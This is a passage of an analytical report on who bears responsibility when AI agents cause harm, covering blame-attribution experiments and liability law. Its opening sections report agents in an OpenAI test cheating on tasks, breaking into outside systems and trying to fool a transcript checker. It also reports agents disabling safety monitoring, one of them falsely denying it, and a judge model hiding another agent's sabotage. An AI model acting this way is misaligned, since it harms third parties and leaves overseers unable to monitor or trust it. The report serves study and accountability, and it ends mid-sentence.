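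The 90% figure doesn't describe the models' typical behaviour, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and those that found the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model and the other 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, but comparing the two models would also require knowing how many agents of each OpenAI had launched.

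After the attack, OpenAI kept the test the same and changed the configuration instead. The models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its public products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls these experiments preliminary, but an effect that large is hard to dismiss. Configuration was a cause, and OpenAI could have changed it beforehand. Even so, a hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers. The real number might have been lower, because agents drew one another in, but better instructions still might not have been enough.

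Buying from a different developer might not have been enough either. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists a Meta model that breached an outside company during a security test and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that left its test environment to look up answers. These cases can't show whether developers are training similar tendencies into their models or are all running tests that are too permissive.

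The August accounts also complicate DeBardeleben's claim about the objective. The test was meant to measure the agents' ability to exploit the flaws themselves, but OpenAI found that they had looked for the answers online instead. One agent wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary", and others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments for the group. In much of the attack, the agents were trying to learn how to fool a checker that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

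DeBardeleben is roughly right if the objective was to get a passing score. If it was to show that a model could exploit a particular flaw, many of the agents had abandoned that objective before they reached Hugging Face. He worries that blaming the model makes a better-aligned model look like the whole solution, and he prefers to ask how a test gave software real power over other people's systems. He accepts that alignment still matters, and the evidence supports working on both alignment and the power that tests give software.

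### Learned behaviour as a cause without blame

A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Models acquire many of their dispositions through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful attempts at a task so that the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When OpenAI reviewed the training after the attack, it found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating too.

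In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time from there and received its reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the attack, which is reasonable, because the increase alone does not show what caused the attack.

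A disposition like this can cause harm without making the agent blameworthy. If a dog bites a visitor, its temperament is a cause of the bite. But if its owner had given it treats for snapping at strangers, an investigator would trace that temperament to the owner. Developers likewise choose what to reward, how closely to check the results and when to deploy a model. DeBardeleben adds a practical reason not to blame the model. People behave better partly because they expect to answer for what they do, but a model has no job or reputation at stake when it acts, even though engineers can change it after a failure.

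The control questions therefore also apply to training. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to teach agents to attack other companies, and OpenAI discovered the increase in cheating only afterwards. But researchers had known for at least a decade that models find unintended ways to earn rewards. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. The people who handled an outage in early July didn't realise how important this was, and the tests resumed.

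OpenAI also had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI is therefore easier to blame for not monitoring the model in July than for the model's disposition, which it may not have recognised during training.

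Almost all the evidence about training comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate the training, and they could not question the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, and it removed some context about how it had trained the model. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about the attack.

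The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to also include *ablation tests*, in which researchers remove part of the training data to study how it influenced the model's behaviour. These tests apply the substitution test to training. They would provide much stronger evidence than a rising line on a graph, but they require access that developers rarely give to outsiders.

Separating a model's disposition from its permissions matters even if the disposition leads back to the developer, because the remedies protect different people. Moving a token protects one company, while retraining or withdrawing the model protects everyone who uses it. And if the developer has published a warning about the disposition, deployers who then give the model broad permissions have their own decision to explain.

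### The October disclosures and the Medicare breach

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was developing a voluntary framework for reporting this kind of incident. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

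A careful employee would probably not read a routine instruction as permission to weaken safety monitoring, although people do sometimes switch off alarms that get in their way. How much the agents' behaviour contributed depends on how the instructions were worded, because some wordings would make that misreading more natural. The role of access is easier to assess, because an agent could weaken the monitoring only if somebody had left it the means to do so.

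A log can show that the model's denial was false, but not why the model produced it. An investigator should record the reason as unknown, because "it was covering its tracks" and "it was only following instructions" would both be guesses. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* notes that public material about an incident often contains so little information that even its severity is hard to grade.

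In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agent's learned behaviour may help to explain the breach, but the delay needs a separate explanation. OpenAI was slow either to discover the breach or to report it to the government. A human contractor who had strayed into the portal could have reported it the same day. A company that gives such work to an agent needs to make somebody responsible for noticing and reporting what the agent does.

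## How people divide blame between agents, users and companies

Readers decide for themselves whom to blame for a failure, even though an investigator can work out what the agent's permissions and its learned behaviour each contributed. A journalist who writes that "the agent went rogue" may protect everyone who equipped it if readers accept the agent as the culprit, but does little harm if they would blame the company anyway. In studies that mostly used invented stories, people blamed AI systems, often heavily, but whether this reduced the blame on humans depended on which humans the story mentioned and what they had done.

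### The bank-hacking experiments

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with nearly 700 British and American adults. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". He doesn't ask it to break the law, but the AI decides to hack hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far Henry and the AI had each caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. The scales were separate, so a participant could give both 100 for blame, or both zero.

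In the first experiment, 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and Henry 45. They also rated the AI as much more of a cause (80.4 against 42.2). They explained their ratings most often by intent and foresight, followed by the AI's autonomy.

In the second experiment, about 160 people each received one of three versions. When Henry explicitly ordered the AI to break into the bank, the ratings reversed, and people blamed Henry (86.7) more than the AI (47.4). The table shows mean blame in these two experiments and in two later ones, each with about 160 people.

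| What happened | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry asked for money; the AI chose to hack (first experiment) | 45 | 78.4 | |
| The same, but Henry wanted the money for a political campaign | 49.7 | 73.7 | |
| Henry ordered the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | |
| The AI chose to hack; its developer had tested it too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
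| Henry ordered the hacking; the developer had ignored a warning from its tests | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| The AI chose to hack, and consisted of a model and a tool | 28.2 | 69.9 (model), 79.3 (tool) | |
| Henry ordered the hacking, and the AI consisted of a model and a tool | 92.9 | 48.1 (model), 49.7 (tool) | |

People blame Henry far less when he doesn't order a crime, but their blame falls no further when he asks for nothing at all. In that version, he only tells the AI that he hopes to raise money for a campaign, and the AI works out for itself that money would bring it influence. His blame rating still averages 49.4. This looks like Elish's original moral crumple zone, although some people may have chosen the middle of the scale because they weren't sure.

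When the AI was following orders, participants distinguished causing the theft from deserving blame for it, rating the AI 62.2 as a cause but only 47.4 for blame. When it chose the crime itself, the two ratings were much closer, at 79.5 and 73.7. Porter and colleagues would object that an AI deserves no blame in either case. Most participants seem to have thought that choosing the means was enough to make it a wrongdoer.

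In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. An AI told Henry to make money quickly, and Henry decided to hack the bank. Participants gave him a blame rating of 93.9, about 20 points higher than the AI's rating for the same decision.

### What changes when a developer appears

Real failures usually involve a company, so the fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In the version where Henry asked only for money, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Henry had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked. Participants blamed the developer most (82.2), followed by the AI (68.5) and Henry (36.4). They also rated the developer higher as a cause (81.8) than the AI that had broken into the accounts (73.3), though that difference could be due to chance.

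People blame a developer they are told was negligent, even when the story also includes an autonomous AI. Adding the developer to the story hardly changed the AI's blame rating but lowered Henry's from 49.7 to 36.4. Like *Blaming Humans and Machines*, this is evidence against the idea that blame is a fixed amount.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human to the story changes only how people judge the other humans. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because they compared people from two separate experiments, and those who read about the developer were on average almost nine years older. Their analysis also found no reliable difference between the fall in Henry's blame and the much smaller fall in the AI's. On the other hand, Henry's blame fell even though he behaved worse in the story with the developer, where he left the AI unsupervised.

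They also argue that the results count against a responsibility gap, since people were still willing to hold humans responsible for what an autonomous AI did. But a responsibility gap concerns whether blaming them would be fair. This story couldn't test that, because the developer had skipped tests that experts said could have predicted the failure.

In the fifth experiment, participants learned that the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame was 28.2, compared with 49.7 when the AI was a single system, although his actions were the same. This comparison is again between separate experiments, but the drop is large. Participants may have spread responsibility over more components and assigned less to him. When Henry had ordered the crime, describing the AI's parts did not reduce his blame.

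A writer could accidentally produce the same effect by treating Cursor and Claude as two culprits in the PocketOS incident and mentioning the stored token only in passing. Readers may then be more lenient towards the person who stored the token. It is still reasonable to name both products, since different companies made them, but the writer should give the token as much prominence.

None of the bank stories mentions permissions. Henry has "standard access", and nobody gives the AI a password or switches off an approval step. The stories also state as fact that the AI "took the initiative" and "decided, autonomously". The experiments therefore show how people assign blame after reading that an AI acted intentionally, but not whether they would still accept that account if they knew how the AI got its access.

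### Mock jurors who could no longer blame the AI

When people rate an AI's blame from 0 to 100, nobody has to pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the AI's share of the blame when somebody does, as in a lawsuit. In November 2026 they reported an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. After some training on fault in negligence law, each participant read two of four stories. They first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. (The paper calls the company the deployer, but in these stories it also developed the AI.) Participants then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the 100% again among the other three.

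One story closely resembles the database deletions. Mr. V, who owns an electronics store, shares a server with Mr. U, who owns a restaurant. Mr. V manages the server but doesn't label the files and ignores two emails recommending free backups. Mr. U gives an AI the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds Mr. V's data. The AI finds the server full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter and deletes them without asking. Mr. V loses $100,000.

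In the first phase, 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They did so in 97 of 389 verdicts, including 37% of the verdicts on the story about deleted data. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for that deletion because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Judgments like this could make an agent a moral crumple zone. Another participant gave the AI 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

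To measure blame leakage, Nguyen and colleagues needed a view of where the AI's share ought to go. They used two. On the *absolute* measure, the company should take all of it. On the *proportional* measure, the three remaining parties should keep the same shares relative to one another. If *a* is the AI's percentage in the first phase, and C₁ and C₂ are the company's percentages in the first and second phases:

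absolute leakage = a − (C₂ − C₁)

proportional leakage = 100 × C₁ ÷ (100 − a) − C₂

Three participants happened to start with identical verdicts on a story about a leaked manuscript. Each gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, their verdicts differed:

- One gave the company 55% and left the others alone, so no blame leaked.
- One gave the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The absolute leakage is 8 points, but the proportional leakage is zero apart from rounding.
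- One gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. The absolute leakage is 25 points and the proportional leakage about 17. The company ended up with less fault than when the AI was sharing it.

On the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, or 73%. It went only to the user in 31 of them, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. On the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. (Two verdicts had given the AI all the fault, so there were no other shares to scale up.)

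The 73% depends on the assumption that the company should answer for everything the AI did. That assumption is doubtful in the shared-server story, where Mr. U gave the AI the password and left out a fact it needed. Applying the control questions would trace part of the deletion to him, so a juror who moves some of the AI's share of the blame to Mr. U may be right. Moving it to Mr. V is harder to justify, because he acted the same way in both phases and the juror had already settled his share.

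The 27% is better evidence of a problem because it excludes people who only scaled up all the remaining shares. But some of those jurors may simply have reconsidered the case, since no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list. Real jurors also never have the option to blame the AI, and someone who has not first assigned it 15% may divide the fault differently. Every participant had a university degree and decided alone, while real jurors deliberate together.

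### The proposal on joint and several liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose a change in American law to protect victims from some of this leakage. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the full compensation from any defendant who is partly at fault. Suppose a jury finds a company 20% at fault for a $100,000 loss and a user with no money 80% at fault. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim receives $20,000, but under joint and several liability the company has to pay the full $100,000. Nguyen and colleagues want this rule to apply when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally cause a single harm that can't be split between them.

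The rule would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. It would not help in the 23 verdicts where blame shifted only to the victim, because the victim's own fault would still reduce the award. Nor would it help if jurors found the company entirely free of fault, as they might if they thought it "wasn't directly involved".

Jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In a third phase, participants learned a liability rule and saw how much money their percentages would cost each party. Learning about joint and several liability raised the proportion of verdicts against the company by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 6.4-point fall to a 7.5-point rise. This is reassuring, though it doesn't rule out a modest effect. Across all the rules the researchers tested, the few participants whose changed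 verdicts affected who had to pay often gave a new factual reason and didn't mention money.

A company that was only 1% at fault might have to pay nearly the whole award. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this could burden small companies and slow the adoption of AI, but they think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it. Their experiment measured jurors' verdicts, not how companies would respond, so it can't show whether they're right.

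### Earlier experiments

In 2018 Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti tested how people responded to stories based on publicised AI failures. According to a summary by Nguyen and colleagues, stories that described a moral violation led people to see more wrongdoing by the AI, but not by the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) had 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Blame depended much more on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution than on what kind of agent Jarvis was. But in versions where people became ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company.

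The robot even got less blame when people became ill than when heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt. Stuart and Kneer call this the *inverse outcome effect*, because people usually blame humans more when the outcome is worse. The effect was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. They favour the explanation that after a real harm, people look for a human who is truly responsible. If so, agents should absorb little of the blame for serious failures. However, participants rated only Jarvis, so the experiment can't show that they blamed anyone else instead.

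*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) used real money to measure what happens to the person who delegates a task. The study took up a remark by the head of Germany's competition authority that "companies can't hide behind algorithms", made after Lufthansa had blamed its booking system for higher fares. At a German university, 149 people solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. For some, the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was a machine exactly as accurate as the people in the room.

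The participants could then reward or fine whoever had made this decision for them, by up to €4. After a failure, people who delegated to a machine received an average of €1.30, while those who relied on their own wrong answers received €0.85. Delegating to a human made almost no difference (€0.83 against €0.73). Delegating to a machine therefore seems to have protected the person who chose it, but only by about €0.45.

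This study comes closer to a deployer's position than the bank stories do, but the effect needs to be replicated. Feier and colleagues did not directly test whether a machine protected people more than a human delegate did, and a significant result with machines alongside a non-significant one with humans doesn't establish that. People also didn't delegate reliably more often to the machine, so they either didn't expect the leniency or didn't care about it. Everyone could see that the machine was as good as a person, so choosing it was reasonable. A deployer who gives an agent an administrator's account for a small task has been more careless and may not get the same leniency.

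### Why the results conflict

Some of these findings only seem to conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Stuart and Kneer found that a robot got less blame than a human in the same job, while Carro and Lagnado found that an AI got more blame than another person in the same story. Both patterns appear in the bank experiments, where the AI got more blame than the man who had asked it for money, but less than a man who made the same criminal choice. For accounts of agent failures, comparing the agent with the other parties in the story is more useful, because they are the ones who may escape blame.

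Whom people hold responsible also depends on what "responsible" means. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments on bail decisions, with 200 people each, and asked about eight kinds of responsibility. People blamed AI systems and humans about equally for the same decision. But they were more likely to say that humans, rather than AI systems, had the task of protecting a defendant's rights or the authority to decide. If the same holds for agents, people could blame one for deleting a database and still think that looking after the database was someone else's job. Participants also expected both AI systems and humans to justify their decisions, which may help explain why an agent's written "confession" attracts so much interest.

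The way people are asked to assign blame also affects their answers. In the bank experiments, participants could blame the AI without blaming anyone else less. The mock jurors had to assign percentages that added up to 100 and had just learned legal tests for fault, and almost two-thirds of them never assigned any blame to the AI. Newspaper readers are probably more like the bank participants, since they don't have to divide a fixed total.

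Small changes in how researchers describe an AI can change whether people judge it more or less harshly than a human. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) told participants about an assistant that deliberately installed harmful software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants judged an unnamed chatbot more harshly than a human assistant, but they judged a named assistant described simply as "an AI" less harshly than a human with the same name.

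In both cases, participants who read about the named AI also considered AIs in general more likely to act immorally, but reading about the named human did not lower their opinion of humans in general. A story about a rogue agent may therefore damage the reputation of products that had nothing to do with the failure. It could also lead readers to conclude that AI is dangerous in general, when they might learn more by asking who gave the agent its access.

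### Experiments on wording

The word "rogue" can draw attention away from permissions, but it may not change whom people blame. Two experiments come close to showing whether wording has that effect.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which roughly 320 people read about an artist and an AI producing a picture. Some read that the AI was a tool the artist used, and others that it was an AI artist with humanlike qualities. The second group gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created its learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. This happened both when the picture sold at a prestigious auction and when it led to a fine for breaching copyright.

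The artist's position is similar to that of a user or deployer, and the technologist's to that of a developer. If the result carries over to agent failures, describing the software as an independent agent would reduce blame for the shop that used it and increase blame for the company that built it. The bank experiments support this only loosely, because Henry's conduct changed between versions, not just the wording. He was blamed far less when the AI chose the crime than when he ordered it, while the developer was blamed heavily in both versions.

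In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested whether the wording of a story about a failure changes how readers assign responsibility. They built on earlier research in which readers blamed a woman more when "she toppled the candle" than when "the candle toppled". In their story, a medical chatbot, Dr. A.I., recommends a dangerous home cure, several people go to hospital and one dies. One version said Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and the other said the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. They analysed ratings from 122 students, who scored each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

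| | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages are almost the same. Petersen and Almor found effects only with a statistical model that accounted for people's experience with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the wording presented it as an agent. In the model, this wording also appeared to reduce the company's responsibility, even though the company's average was slightly higher. Because the results depend so much on the analysis, the safest conclusion is that changing the grammar had little effect on most readers. Both versions also ended with families preparing to sue the company, which may have led readers of both to blame it.

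The AI's average rating was about 49, but students disagreed sharply. The most common rating was zero, with further clusters at 50 and 100. Some students apparently thought that an AI can't be responsible for anything, while others held it fully responsible. The quarter of students with the least experience of AI gave it an average of about 60, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. A general audience may therefore react quite differently from software engineers to an account of an agent failure.

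In a separate experiment on art, Epstein and colleagues found that people who saw more humanlike qualities in the AI gave it more responsibility. But among the mock jurors, Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between seeing AI systems as having minds and blaming them. Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems people use every day, while Epstein and colleagues asked about the one in the story, so a reader's general view of AI may matter less than how a writer describes the particular agent.

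### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to compare "the agent went rogue" with a neutral account of the same failure. The word "rogue" appears in one of Carro and Lagnado's stories, where a "rogue AI system" orders a character named Henry to hack a bank, but that story differs from the others in too many ways to isolate the word's effect. No experiment seems to have tested whether telling readers what permissions an agent had, and who granted them, changes how they assign blame.

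In the mock-juror study, participants said whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more of the duty and ability to prevent the harm received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of cases, compared with 58% when the fault percentages were shuffled at random. This suggests that readers who learn that a company could easily have limited an agent's access will blame the company more. But this is only a correlation, and participants may have decided whom to blame first and then judged the duties to match.

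A direct test of whether the word "rogue" reduces the blame readers place on Replit would need four versions of a story like Lemkin's. Half the readers would read that the agent "went rogue" and the other half that it deleted the database. Within each half, some would also read that Replit had used one database for both testing and live records. If "rogue" reduced Replit's blame only among readers who weren't told about the shared database, a writer could prevent the effect by mentioning the shared database. If it reduced Replit's blame even among those who were told, the writer would also have to drop the word.

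## Who can be held liable when an agent causes harm

An AI agent has no assets, legal standing or career to lose, so blaming it does not compensate anyone. Whoever suffered the loss must either bear it or recover it from a person or company by showing why someone who built, equipped or used the agent should pay.

### Consequences that never reach the agent

DeBardeleben uses the term *accountability asymmetry* for a mismatch between delegating work to a person and delegating it to software. In his example, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could finish the job by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, but either change might hide a real problem. A scientist who takes that shortcut knows it could damage their own future, but the agent has no such future, so the people and institutions around it bear the consequences.

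One objection is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and under the law, companies answer for their machines. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right, and he does not want to move blame from the deployer to the model. He is concerned about timing, because a lawsuit comes after the failure. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but the company's fear of a lawsuit does not stop an agent that is about to skip a check.

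He therefore argues that liability has to lead to controls that are in place before the agent acts. The online shop's worry about compensating its customers helps only if it leads someone to restrict the agent to an account that can't delete live data, or to add an approval step the agent can't skip. His main rule is that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. Adding a second AI model doesn't automatically satisfy this rule. He cites simulations by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

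Developers could in theory give agents something to lose. DeBardeleben is wary of this, because an agent with a strong interest in keeping its position might hide its defects or resist shutdown.

He is less convincing when he writes that consequences land on the people and institutions "responsible for the system". At PocketOS, many of them fell on car rental firms that had not deployed the agent. A responsible party bears such a loss only if a contract, a court or a settlement requires it to.

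### The responsibility gap, premise by premise

It is easier to justify making a company pay if somebody there deserves blame. The philosophers Andreas Matthias, writing in 2004 about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow, writing in 2007 about autonomous weapons, argued that sometimes nobody does. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, reconstructs the problem before answering it. The argument goes roughly like this:

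1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and enough knowledge of what it might do.
2. When an autonomous system causes a harm, sometimes no human had enough control over its workings or enough knowledge of them.
3. The system is not a moral agent, so it can't deserve blame either.
4. For some harms, therefore, nobody deserves blame.

The first premise reflects ordinary morality, since few people would blame a driver whose brakes failed a day after a proper service. Sparrow supported the third premise by arguing that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that nobody can punish a machine. Porter also accepts the third premise for today's systems, though she thinks future ones might bear a small share of responsibility.

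Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. It is false for many agent failures, including the one at PocketOS, where several people could have prevented the deletion. Porter concludes that the premise holds only in some cases, particularly when nobody foresaw the harm. She denies that a responsibility gap follows, because she thinks people can be responsible without having controlled the immediate cause.

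### Foreseeing a kind of harm

A deployer can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the act that brings it about. The House of Lords applied this distinction in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the Lords still found the Post Office liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them.

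The shop is in a similar position. Its owner could not have predicted which command the agent would run, or why, but anyone who gives software permission to delete customer records can foresee that it may delete them, and can remove that permission.

Porter reaches a similar conclusion through delegation. Whoever decides to hand a task to an autonomous system remains answerable for what it does, even though their control lapses once it starts work. She applies this to the person who delegates on the spot and to the people who designed, constrained and approved the system. Whether any of them deserve blame is a separate question, and her standard is strict. They deserve it if they were negligent, if they weighed the risk without considering moral values, or if the purpose didn't justify imposing that risk on others.

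This reply to the responsibility gap depends on how broadly one describes the harm. The operator of MJ Rathbun could have foreseen that an agent with a blog might "do something harmful online", but so could anyone who connects an agent to the internet, and the description is too vague to show what they should prevent. "A researched attack on a named volunteer" is specific enough to act on, but the operator probably couldn't have foreseen it. The reply works best when the kind of harm suggests a precaution, as the risk of deletion suggests restricting the account's permissions.

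Knowledge may also be spread among several parties. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic knew how its model sometimes behaved and Crane knew he had created a token, but each could foresee only part of the harm.

The hardest cases are those in which everyone took care. Porter imagines a care home with robots that help residents to stand. The developers worked with physical therapists, and the robots adjust to each person. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and together these cause the robot to wrench his shoulders. This kind of harm was foreseeable, since a machine that lifts people might hurt one of them. But the home had good reasons to use the robots, and nobody seems to have been careless. Porter still traces the harm to the people who delegated the lifting, but they may not deserve blame. This leaves something close to the responsibility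 gap that Matthias and Sparrow described. The resident still needs compensation, which is a reason for the law to make somebody pay without proof of fault.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares to travel to his grandmother's funeral. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page on the site had the correct rule, that he had to apply before flying. The airline refused him the discount, and he complained to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

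In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly given him false information through its chatbot, and that he had reasonably relied on that information and lost money (Sookman, 2024). Air Canada replied that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told him.

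Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a "separate legal entity". The case is famous because the airline supposedly made that claim itself, and a news report that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in *AB 316* (2025) attributes the phrase to the airline. The airline's actual argument was in one way more extreme, since taken literally it would also excuse Air Canada for mistakes by its human staff.

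Moffatt's victory is less relevant to AI agents than its fame suggests. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot, and Sookman notes a later report that the chatbot did not use AI. He also regrets that the tribunal explained so little about why the airline had been negligent. A company that can show how it trained and tested its chatbot might win the next case. Air Canada also does not seem to have relied on any disclaimer in its terms. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and it did not need to divide responsibility between the airline and a software supplier because the airline was the only company before it.

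Courts reached similar results long before chatbots. In a 1972 American case, an insurance company's computer renewed a policy, and the court held the company to the contract. It reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers supply. That reasoning fits a language model badly, because nobody at Cursor or Anthropic wrote an instruction to delete PocketOS's data. The rule that a business is responsible for its machines will probably survive, but judges will need a better reason for it, such as that the business chose to use the machine and could limit what it was able to do.

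### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has turned part of that rule into a statute. Under Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, passed as AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had mainly children in mind. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

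The Senate committee found no example of a defendant who had successfully used the argument that the law now bans, and it cited *Moffatt* as a case where the argument had failed. The law is therefore a precaution. It is also narrow, because it gives victims no new right to sue. They still have to prove every part of their case, such as that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm.

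Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about what an AI system had done. Such evidence can help show what caused a harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and who else was at fault. Lawmakers amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *AB 316* (2025). The final text lets defendants present evidence on all three questions.

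Defendants can bring back part of the responsibility gap by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. A company cannot defend itself in a California court by saying that its agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen the agent's behavior, which relies on many of the same facts. Judges will have to decide where one argument ends and the other begins. The distinction is still useful because an argument about foreseeability, unlike a claim that the agent acted by itself, raises questions about what the company tested, what it had seen before and which permissions it granted.

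The law also allows a defendant to blame "any other person or entity". If the rental firms sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS could point to Railway's immediate deletion or Cursor's handling of approvals. It could not assign a share of the blame to Claude as if the model were another defendant. Presumably a court would not treat the model as an "entity", since that would defeat the purpose of the law.

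### The EU directive that applies from 9 December

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires a manufacturer to compensate people harmed by its defective products, whether or not it was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and "product" now expressly includes software.

The directive covers products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026, so no court had applied it as of early that month. An agent released in November stays under the 1985 rules, unless perhaps a later update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

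EU countries also have to write the directive into their own law, and a victim generally can't sue a company under the directive itself. By August, three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had prepared drafts, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. As of 4 December, Austria's government still had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The rights of someone harmed on 9 December may therefore depend on which country they live in.

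The directive offers no compensation for most of the agent failures in the news. Only natural persons can claim, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS and SaaStr could not have recovered anything. It does help private users, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, tells German consumers that they will be able to claim for lost data. A family may have a claim, for example, if it buys an agent to tidy its computer and the agent deletes the family photographs.

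ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves clients to bear financial losses caused by its AI agent. ActuIA says the directive covers harm to people, not lost money, but it also covers damage to private property and data, and any financial loss that follows from such harm. An agent that only makes a bad trade has not harmed people, property or data, so the client would need another legal basis for a claim.

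For the family with the missing photographs, the directive handles several problems that have come up in agent failures:

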